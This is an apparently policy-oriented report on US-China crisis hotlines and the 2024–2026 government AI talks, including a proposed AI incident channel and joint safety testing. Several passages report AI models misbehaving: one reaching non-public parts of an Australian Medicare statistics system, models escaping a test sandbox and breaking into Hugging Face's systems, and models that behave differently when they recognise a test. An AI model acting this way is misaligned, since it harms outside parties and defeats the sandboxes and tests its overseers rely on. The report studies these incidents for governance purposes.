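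Disagreements inside the Trump administration delayed the memorandum, according to Tserkovny (2026), who relayed the South China Morning Post's reporting in the Russian magazine *Profil*. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no signed memorandum. The same day, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

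### What each government thinks a hotline is for

American officials think a channel matters most when relations are bad. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and Freeman and McFarland suggest this led Americans to expect a quick reply to any urgent message. In talks in December 2025, Smith again asked the Chinese military for a wider range of channels to help manage and calm crises (U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*).

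Beijing tends to treat military contact as a result of good relations. Freeman writes that Xi has made contact conditional on them, and that China often cuts it off in a crisis and reopens talks when it wants to improve ties. When China refused Austin's call in 2023, its defense ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Chinese officials think the main danger comes from Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its core interests, so they see hotlines as a distraction.

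Chinese analysts give more specific reasons. The best known is that safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing. Critics who make this argument compare a hotline to a seatbelt that encourages a driver to speed. Suppose that rules for encounters halve the chance of a collision on each American surveillance flight, and that the added safety leads Washington to fly 50 percent more of them. Collisions would fall by a quarter, which Washington would call a success, but China would face more of the flights it objects to.

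The argument is coherent, but it holds only if American commanders fly more because of the rules. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders believe something like this, but don't show that it has happened. The argument explains China's doubts about rules for encounters better than it explains the unanswered calls, since talking to Austin about a balloon would not have permitted any flights.

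A legal dispute makes the problem worse. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls the resources within 200 miles of its shore. China and several other countries claim further rights in this zone, while the United States treats the waters as open to its military. Common rules protected Soviet ships in many places because the Soviet Navy operated around the world, but with China, they have mostly protected American forces near the Chinese coast. China's interest in the rules should grow as its navy operates farther from home.

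Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in power, whereas China is weaker than the United States and can't risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that China puts building its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons ahead of reassurance and is highly secretive while it does so. If they are right, China may become more willing to talk as its forces grow, although many Americans would find that growth alarming.

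Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a leader who wants the other side to worry has little reason to answer a hotline call. They also say the Chinese system discourages officials below the top leadership from speaking to foreigners until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. Lower-ranking officials who spoke sooner could face charges of foreign influence.

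The slow system could explain the 12-hour delay in 2001, but not the balloon case, in which the minister declined fairly promptly. The 2020 call may be the most revealing one in the table, because China feared an attack and its military took the call when it wanted to know what the Americans were going to do. In 1999, 2022 and 2023, Beijing was angry about something Washington had done and showed it by staying silent. Chinese leaders may therefore answer in the most dangerous kind of crisis even though they ignore calls in lesser ones, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

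Some Americans also object to naval agreements with China. Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that existing rules are enough, and that a pact modeled on the U.S.-Soviet one would raise the standing of China's navy by suggesting that it was the equal of the American and Soviet navies. Others doubt that misunderstanding is the problem. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command American forces in the Pacific, said he believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If so, complaints to their superiors would only confirm that the crews were following orders.

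### What each suspension costs

China's refusal to take a call is weak evidence that it is greedy. A security-seeking government might also refuse because it thought hotlines mainly helped American patrols, or because it wanted to protest over Taiwan without using force. American officials who treat every unanswered call as a sign of hostility are probably drawing too strong a conclusion.

Suspending talks harms the channel itself. Each suspension makes the next silence harder to interpret and removes routine meetings where officers could have dealt with small complaints. The two governments then spend months negotiating to restore contacts they already had. The agreements of 1998, 2008 and 2014 all followed periods of tension, as did the working group of 2020. Beijing seems to value these negotiations as a way to repair relations, so a new agreement shows that it wants better relations at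 the moment but gives little indication of what it will do in the next quarrel.

Even when a channel stays open, replacing the people who use it can erase the track record they built. Saunders and King (2026), in *From Pandemic to Purges*, found that Chinese investigations and purges had removed five of the six officers on the Central Military Commission, the body that runs China's armed forces. Senior Chinese officers' meetings with foreign counterparts fell from 86 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, and Defense Minister Dong Jun handled 80 percent of the 2025 meetings. Unlike his predecessors, Dong doesn't sit on the commission, so an American defense secretary who reaches him is talking to someone with limited authority. Much of what Americans learned from dealing with the purged officers is now useless.

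### Can a channel survive a quarrel over Taiwan or trade?

The Soviet case can make shielding military talks from political disputes look more natural than it was. In 1980, the Americans nearly postponed a review, but they went to Moscow because a lawyer made a good argument for going. A channel survives a dispute when someone in each government can explain why cutting it would hurt their own side.

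The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes a stronger legal form. Warner, the U.S. Navy secretary, signed the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on behalf of the president, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed for the Soviet premier. The agreements with China are only between defense ministries, so China's central government can order its ministry to break them off. An agreement between the presidents might carry more weight, but it wouldn't help much if a president were the one who wanted to protest. The 1998 telephone line was between the presidents, and Jiang still refused Clinton's call about the Belgrade bombing.

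The more recent record is a little more encouraging. In 2024, China canceled the nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan but kept the maritime talks. They also continued in 2025 despite the tariff dispute, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). So Beijing can keep a practical channel open during a trade dispute, and sometimes after arms sales. A visit like Pelosi's would be a much harder test. In July 2026, China's ambassador welcomed the improvement in military ties but listed Taiwan first among four "red lines".

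China has also kept a channel open through far worse relations. From the 1950s until 1971, American and Chinese officials held regular talks even though neither government recognized the other and President Dwight Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons. Freeman and McFarland say that the talks may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but that people credit them with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments. They recommend similar low-profile meetings today. Both governments would find it easier to continue such meetings during a quarrel, because canceling a meeting that few people know about would be a poor public protest.

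Privacy would also help with complaints. Chinese commanders now often learn from social media that the Americans think a Chinese pilot behaved dangerously. After that publicity, an admiral is unlikely to admit a mistake the way his Soviet counterpart did in the 1980s. Washington could start complaining privately without Beijing's agreement, though it would give up a way to embarrass China and show allies what their own crews may face.

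Unofficial contacts can carry messages too. In 2020, participants in Track 2 talks told the Pentagon about China's fears, which helped Milley know what to say. One such forum brings together retired generals and admirals from both countries. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* recommends more of these talks, along with regular links between operational military units. But retired officers can't command forces, and links between units couldn't do much unless Beijing let serving officers speak.

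The risk researcher Christian Ruhl has proposed something more modest, a text-only hotline that lets the recipient confirm receipt of a message without answering it. A junior Chinese officer could safely do that while his superiors decided what to say. In 2001, this might have spared the Americans some of the 12 hours they spent wondering whether anyone was listening. It would have made no difference in 2023, when China's defense minister knew that Austin wanted to talk and refused.

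## What have the two governments' talks on AI achieved so far?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and more than two years passed before they held another round. In the meantime, most contact was between scientists, scholars and retired officials, some of whom had been meeting since 2019.

### The unofficial talks

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS has averaged about two rounds a year. Another Track 2 series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023. It brings together senior AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September,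 they asked governments to make emergency arrangements, including incident reporting.

Other experts hold talks on the digital economy. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth round, where they spoke off the record about AI, semiconductors and ways for the two governments to communicate more.

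Some of these ideas later appeared in official agreements, but it's hard to show that officials got them from the experts. On May 12, 2026, the day before President Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao published her proposals for exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November, both were on the American agenda. But the American side proposed the incident channel, an idea that would occur to anyone who remembers the Cold War hotline. Pugwash's black boxes present the same problem, since neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew where that idea came from.

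Governments also influence scholars. On May 19, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the two AI powers should work together so that AI "better serves the progress of human civilisation" (Malay Mail, 2026). A month later, Xiao and colleagues opened their report on the Brookings dialogue with almost the same sentence. An American who hears such phrases from a Tsinghua scholar learns something about Beijing's official position but gets little independent evidence of what Chinese officials want.

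Chinese experts may have helped restart the official talks, or at least shown that Beijing would welcome them. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the policy debate in China, reports that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for a revival of the Track 1 dialogue at Davos in January 2026. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Three months later, the presidents agreed to resume talks.

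### Geneva and the nuclear statement

MacCarthy and Schonander describe the Geneva meeting as a "mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The participants listed in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) make the contrast look less sharp. China's delegation included its foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, but also its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and its internet regulator, which writes many of its AI rules.

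Accounts also differ on what the delegations discussed. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but the American list includes the White House and the State and Commerce Departments, not the Pentagon. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, recalls a wider agenda of AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern.

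Neither government announced an agreement after the meeting, and each used its public account to complain about the other. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

Sun thinks the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in official dialogue, but no second round followed in 2024 or 2025. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a Sandia report, calls the results of the official talks "modest". One meeting shows little about what either government wants. A series might have shown more, if each side had come to each meeting with what it had promised at the one before.

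The most important result came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in closely matching words. The newsletter article credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement, but MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already favored this restraint.

The statement exposed neither side to much risk. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for its nuclear forces. China had never made such a pledge, so Washington learned a little more from the statement than Beijing did. That still wasn't much, because even a greedy government would want to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, and no inspector can see what software a rival uses in its nuclear command system.

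The two governments also haven't said in public what "human control" requires. An officer who has two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation is formally in control but has little time to assess it. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, and he wants the two governments to agree on red lines and more detailed ways of assessing the risks. He also suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to join the pledge. He was still proposing these steps in May 2026, 18 months after Lima.

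### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days after he left, China announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The two-sentence announcement, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no agenda or date. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan in interviews.

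Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, so a campaign against the spread of models could hurt them more than their American rivals. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote during Trump's visit that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. She also said China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States alone had defined.

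Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after 18, on September 20 in New York, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only once in its text, to report that the two teams "also held dialogues" on it. China's commerce ministry later described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

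The trade talks were a practical place to restart the AI talks. They were already in their eighth round, and the people leading them could speak to their presidents. Both governments sent economic officials, so the delegations matched this time. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions and may be tempted to treat safety as one more thing to trade. A breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

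Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. The American wording below is as Stan quotes or reports it. The Chinese wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and from Guo's remarks two days later in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

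| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| The next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Global rules | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser) | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Guo) |

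The texts closely match on what the two sides will do, but they use different names for the technology. The White House said that both presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Chinese officials still call it AI.

The disagreement over global rules is more serious. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out. The two sides could still meet, but American officials may come to see the talks as a way for China to restrict the United States because it is in the lead, while Chinese officials may conclude that Washington wants no limits on its own models.

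The summit still produced more than the Geneva talks had, because the governments made promises that each could check, including one to meet again in November. AI was a small part of the summit, though. It comes seventh in China's list of eight results.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. China's public statements did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

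It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for it. Two days later, Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments may count that conversation as the exchange. If officials also held a separate session to compare how they test models, they have not widely publicized it.

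The two governments know whether they met, so public uncertainty about it need not affect how much they trust each other. But it makes the dialogue harder to defend at home, because supporters can't show a member of Congress who thinks the talks are pointless a promise that China kept.

In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but he gave no details. His position seems to have moved a little since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he still opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

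The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No joint text from the summit mentions the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

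The agreement Bessent described covers far more than the Lima statement, but it is weaker in most other ways. In Lima, both governments put the same commitment in writing, whereas here an American official described an understanding that China had expressed only as general support for human control of AI. China could later let AI systems choose and attack targets by themselves without breaking any promise it has published.

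The words "involved" and "major" are also vague. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in one minute is involved in the decision, and a swarm of drones that sinks a patrol boat might not count as a major action. Neither government could tell from a strike whether a person or a program had launched the missile, so it could not know whether the other had kept its word. A greedy state could therefore agree to all this without giving anything up. The understanding might still be useful if it leads the two militaries to define those words together.

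### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China's complaint in Geneva was largely about these restrictions. Washington complains that Chinese companies copy American models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers and training new models on them. Both disputes have continued throughout the talks.

Shortly before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. In September, three American agencies made their accusation against six Chinese companies, and the two governments held their first round of AI talks. In November, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the presidents met in Shenzhen. None of this stopped the meetings, which suggests that the talks are more resilient than they appear, or perhaps that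 neither side expects much from them.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans had asked for the September talks because they feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The same commentators expected more American controls whatever happened in the talks. People who believe that fear brought the Americans to the table will attribute an American offer to China's strength rather than to good intentions, much as the Reagan administration credited its own toughness for Gorbachev's concessions.

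The chip controls are weak evidence that the United States is greedy, because a security-seeking government that feared Chinese military AI would probably restrict chips too. They affect cooperation mainly by making it riskier for China. With fewer chips, China has more to lose from a limit on its models. It also has more to fear from explaining how it tests them, since Washington could use what it learned to choose the next controls.

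The accusations of copying have a similar effect on the American side. To compare safety tests in any depth, experts have to discuss how a model behaves, where its defenses fail and sometimes how its developers trained it. American officials who think China is already taking this kind of information will be slow to approve these discussions. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said the two sides might start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but he warned that distrust could hinder progress.

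MacCarthy and Schonander's plan to keep such disputes out of the safety dialogue is sensible in principle, but the two governments have so far handled the subjects together. Bessent has led both the trade talks and the work on AI, and Asia Times reports that protecting intellectual property was expected to be near the top of the September agenda.

### The incident channel

The channel for AI incidents could reveal more about the two governments' intentions than anything else they have agreed on, but they have published very little about it. Bessent says it would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. At the talks before the September summit, the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. In mid-November, officials were still setting up the channel.

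Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel. That matters because a junior Chinese official might have to wait for the leadership before replying, as happened in past military crises. On the American side, private companies run the most advanced models and usually discover their failures first, so the government can only pass on what the companies tell it.

It is also unclear which incidents would qualify for a report and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dispute over names might matter here, because a serious failure in an older, simpler system is clearly an AI incident but may not be a "super intelligence" incident.

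One case shows how hard it is to set the threshold. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the system had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted to know within hours, but many American officials might have considered the incident too minor for a channel between governments.

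Finally, neither side has said what the recipient of an alert should do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that unless the two sides share criteria and agree on how to respond, one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. If one side reported that a model had escaped its developers' control, the other might help, disconnect its own networks or put its forces on alert.

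### What a report would reveal

A government takes a risk when it reports its own failure, because it admits that its safeguards did not work and may reveal how capable its models have become. A Chinese report that a model had broken out of a secure system could lead Washington to tighten chip controls further. An American report could show Chinese hackers where to look for weaknesses.

A greedy state would usually lose more by reporting a serious AI failure that had stayed inside its own laboratories, because it would be warning its rival about an ability it hoped to use. A security-seeking state gains something from the report, since it wants its rival to avoid the same accident. Suppose a government's trust in its rival, meaning the probability that the rival is security-seeking, is 0.10. A statement in favor of human control would barely change that, because nearly any state would sign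 one. But if 50 percent of security-seeking states and 15 percent of greedy ones would report such a failure, one report would raise the government's trust to 0.27.

A clear threshold for reporting failures would also make silence informative. On the same figures, if a government later discovered that its rival had hidden a failure it was supposed to report, trust would fall from 0.10 to 0.06. Without a threshold, the rival could say that the failure did not qualify, and many security-seeking states would keep quiet too. If 80 percent of security-seeking states and 90 percent of greedy states stayed silent, the discovery would lower trust only to 0.09.

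The most urgent reports would reveal less about intentions, because greedy and security-seeking states would both send them. If a Chinese AI system malfunctioned and began shutting down American power stations, Beijing would want to explain immediately because Washington might retaliate. The alert could prevent a war, but it would do little to change how much the two governments trust each other.

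A greedy state could also attack and then falsely report an accident. Suppose American officials see a 20 percent chance that the shutdown is deliberate. If China would report 70 percent of accidents and send a false report after 40 percent of attacks, a report would lower the officials' estimate only to 12.5 percent. If the report had to include computer records that China could fake after only 5 percent of attacks, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. Those records would also reveal a good deal about how the Chinese system worked, so Beijing would have to decide during a crisis how many of them to hand over.

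## Which exchanges on AI could build trust at an acceptable risk?

An incident channel helps only when something goes wrong. American and Chinese experts could exchange many other things before then, from definitions of technical terms to tests of each other's models. These proposed exchanges differ widely in how much a greedy government could gain from them and how much they would reveal about what either government wants.

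### Three tests

The first test of any proposed exchange is what a greedy partner could gain from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names four dangers of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities. It could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that the experts are trying to protect. Or it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides will use.

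The second test is how much the exchange would reveal about a state's intentions. An exchange can build trust only if a security-seeking state is noticeably more likely than a greedy one to carry it out.

An exchange passes the third test if each side can see that the other has followed through. In 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online with the intent of helping its own companies. Jay Kimmel, a former U.S. diplomat who wrote about the AI talks in September 2026, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

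An exchange also reveals less when one side can't see clearly what the other is doing. In the imagined safety tests, for example, the visitors couldn't tell whether they had seen the host's real methods.

The exchanges to look for are those in which a greedy state would give up much more by taking part than its partner would gain. Such exchanges can pass both of the first two tests, which seem to conflict because any government would join an exchange that exposed nobody to any risk. For example, a government that admits a failure of its own AI may embarrass itself badly while telling its rival almost nothing about how to build a better model.

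### Agreeing on terms

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find common concerns. The researchers found the closest agreement on making AI systems reliable and telling users how the systems work. Agreement was moderate on dangerous abilities and how to test for them, and weak on privacy. The findings are becoming dated, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and President Trump has since rescinded the American order they relied on most.

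The same term can also mean different things in Washington and Beijing. Kimmel notes that Xi's calls for "secure and controllable" AI may refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

Bucknall and colleagues think shared definitions and procedures are among the safest subjects for rivals to work on together, because experts mostly write down what both sides already know. They suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident. A greedy partner would gain little from this work, though countries have sometimes used international standards to favor their own companies.

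The work on definitions would reveal almost nothing about intentions, since a greedy state would want clear definitions too. It would be useful later, because it would supply the reporting threshold that the incident channel still lacks. The experts could test a definition by separately classifying the same 20 imaginary incidents and comparing their answers. Any incidents they disagreed on would show where the definition needs work.

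### Explaining failures and rehearsing for them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

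*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the think tank Center for American Progress wrote before the September talks, proposes that American officials begin with a technical briefing on this attack and take questions from the Chinese side. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing China what Americans are observing is a powerful way to influence it.

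An audience seeking sensitive information would gain little from the briefing, because OpenAI has already published a technical report on the attack. The report covers the previously unknown software flaw that the models used to escape, how the company responded, and what it is changing. OpenAI also kept adding to a public account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, from July to September. The risk is that a well-prepared visitor would ask how capable the unreleased model was and which safeguards still don't work, so the hosts would need to decide beforehand which questions they won't answer.

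For the same reason, the briefing would reveal little about American intentions, because the facts are public and a company published them. Chinese officials would reveal more if they responded by describing a Chinese model failure that no foreigner had heard of. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests working up to this through "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add to it.

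An account of an accident is easier to check if the accident had an outside victim. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack, so a false American account would risk exposure. Chinese experts may also know something about the attack, since Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. There would be no such check on an account of a failure that stayed inside one laboratory.

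Exercises would prepare officials for failures that haven't happened yet. In a joint exercise, the two sides might work through an imaginary case in which an American AI system shuts down a Chinese port. A greedy partner could learn how fast the other government makes decisions and what it would treat as an attack, which it could use in a real crisis. Parallel exercises would give away less. Each government would run the same case at home, then send the other a written account of what it had decided and why.

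Neither kind of exercise would reveal much about intentions, because nobody gives up anything in a game. But the written accounts could show each side where it would have misread the other. For example, they might show that the American players waited six hours to explain the failure, while the Chinese players cut off the port's foreign connections after two hours. The governments would learn less if the players were scholars, who don't make these decisions.

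### Publishing research and fixing software

The Center for American Progress also wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not do the same, since better methods could make Chinese models safer. Chinese companies might build the methods into the models they release for anyone to download.

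Bucknall and colleagues recall a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Alignment research is harder to separate from the rest of AI. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model both safer and more useful. An army would much prefer an AI system that reliably follows orders, so the Center for American Progress seems to go too far when it says that better alignment is not a long-term competitive advantage.

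Publication is only moderately informative about a government's aims, because others can't see what a country keeps back and researchers publish to advance their own careers. We would learn more if a government persuaded its companies to release a safety method that they wanted to keep to themselves.

Kimmel's article also proposes using new AI models to find and repair flaws in the open-source software that both countries use. In principle, reporting these flaws could reveal a good deal about a government's intentions, because a spy agency that reports a flaw gives up the chance to exploit it, and a government planning attacks on its rival would have more reason to keep the most useful ones secret. But neither side could tell how many flaws the other had found and not reported. A partner might also exploit a flaw before others had installed the repair, so the experts would have to fix the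 flaw before describing it to the other side.

### Comparing tests and testing together

The exchange on testing that Bessent expects could cover some problems that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named at the same event as Chan. One is how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Another is how to build a sandbox that a model can't escape. Developers in both countries need to solve these problems before they can rely on their own safety tests.

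Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about tests than about definitions. To find out the most that a model can do, testers have to find techniques that draw out its abilities, and the same techniques can make the model better at its ordinary work. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A precise score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress toward it. Tests for false or biased answers don't carry this risk, and comparing the software that developers use to monitor a model probably doesn't either.

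In joint testing, experts from both countries would test a model together. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could do serious harm, and wants a working group to find out what China means by this. Joint testing is the riskiest of these exchanges, because the visitors may need access to the model and to the host's testing systems, and could tamper with either. It could also reveal the most if the host brings a model it cares about, but the host could bring a weaker one and the visitors might never know.

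The experts could avoid most of these problems by testing a model that anyone can download. Each team could run its own copy at home, so the host couldn't swap the model or rig the computers. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, so China would expose little that isn't already public. But the leading American developers don't offer their best models for download, so the United States would have to choose between offering a weaker model and taking a much larger risk.

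### A test for biological misuse

Xiao considers biological misuse and AI-enabled cyberattacks the two best places to start. Kimmel polled seven former U.S. officials and six people who take part in Track 2 talks or work on AI safety, asking them to rate the usefulness and feasibility of 12 topics. Controls on biological risks ranked near the top on the two ratings combined. But the former officials rated only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software above 50 percent for feasibility. A poll of thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, is weak evidence, but the officials' experience of failed talks deserves some weight.

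The two countries would first have to agree on what a biological test measures. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the American order of 2023 focused on how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A Chinese government think tank that tests models instead treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The think tank has since renamed the category. A Chinese standards committee mentioned biological and chemical weapons in one draft of its rules but removed them from a later one. A model could pass a test for forbidden content by refusing obvious questions and still give a lot of help to a patient, careful person.

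Suppose the experts agree to measure added ability. They recruit 100 people with the same basic training in biology and give them a demanding but harmless laboratory task. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Graders then score the results without knowing who had the model. If 10 of the 50 people without the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with it do, the model seems to have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. With so few people, though, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points.

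Suppose both countries have a rule that a developer must strengthen a model's safeguards if the model adds more than 10 points. One country applies the rule as soon as the best estimate passes 10, and the other waits until it is confident that the true figure is above 10. They would reach opposite decisions from the same result. The experts could discover this difference without discussing any dangerous organisms.

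| Part of the test | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question it asks, the participants' training, the time limit and the scoring | Yes | The other side can judge whether the test is any good |
| The harmless practice task | Yes, in full | The other side can repeat it |
| The threshold, and what a developer must do when a model crosses it | Yes | The other side can check later conduct against it |
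| Questions and answers about dangerous organisms | No | A leak could help terrorists |
| Ways of drawing out a model's best performance | No | They could improve the rival's models |
| The safeguards that failed, and how | No | Attackers could use the same weaknesses |

The secrets in the table are dangerous mainly because they might leak. A government that wanted biological weapons could employ trained biologists, so it would probably gain less from the test questions than a terrorist group would. Each additional person who holds a copy increases the risk of a leak, even if both governments are security-seeking. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure computing environments that keep test questions private. If these prove reliable, one country could test the other's model on its own hidden questions and report only the result.

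The Americans would learn whether Chinese testers measure added ability, and who in China can stop a release. The Chinese would learn what result would lead Washington to delay an American model, and whether Washington holds American companies to the rule as strictly as it wants Chinese companies held to it. Chinese state media complained of such a double standard before the September talks.

Neither side would learn much about the other's intentions from its taking part, as with any joint work against terrorists. Holding back a commercially valuable model that crossed the threshold would be better evidence. If 60 percent of security-seeking states and 30 percent of greedy ones would do this, seeing a government do it should raise trust from 0.10 to 0.18.

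It is also fairly easy to check whether a country has followed through if people can download the model. American testers could run a new Chinese model themselves and find out whether it exceeds the Chinese threshold. Chinese testers could not test an American model as well if they can reach it only through the company's website, and they may not be able to reach it at all. Washington could partly make up for this by publishing its reasons whenever it delays a model.

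### Military AI

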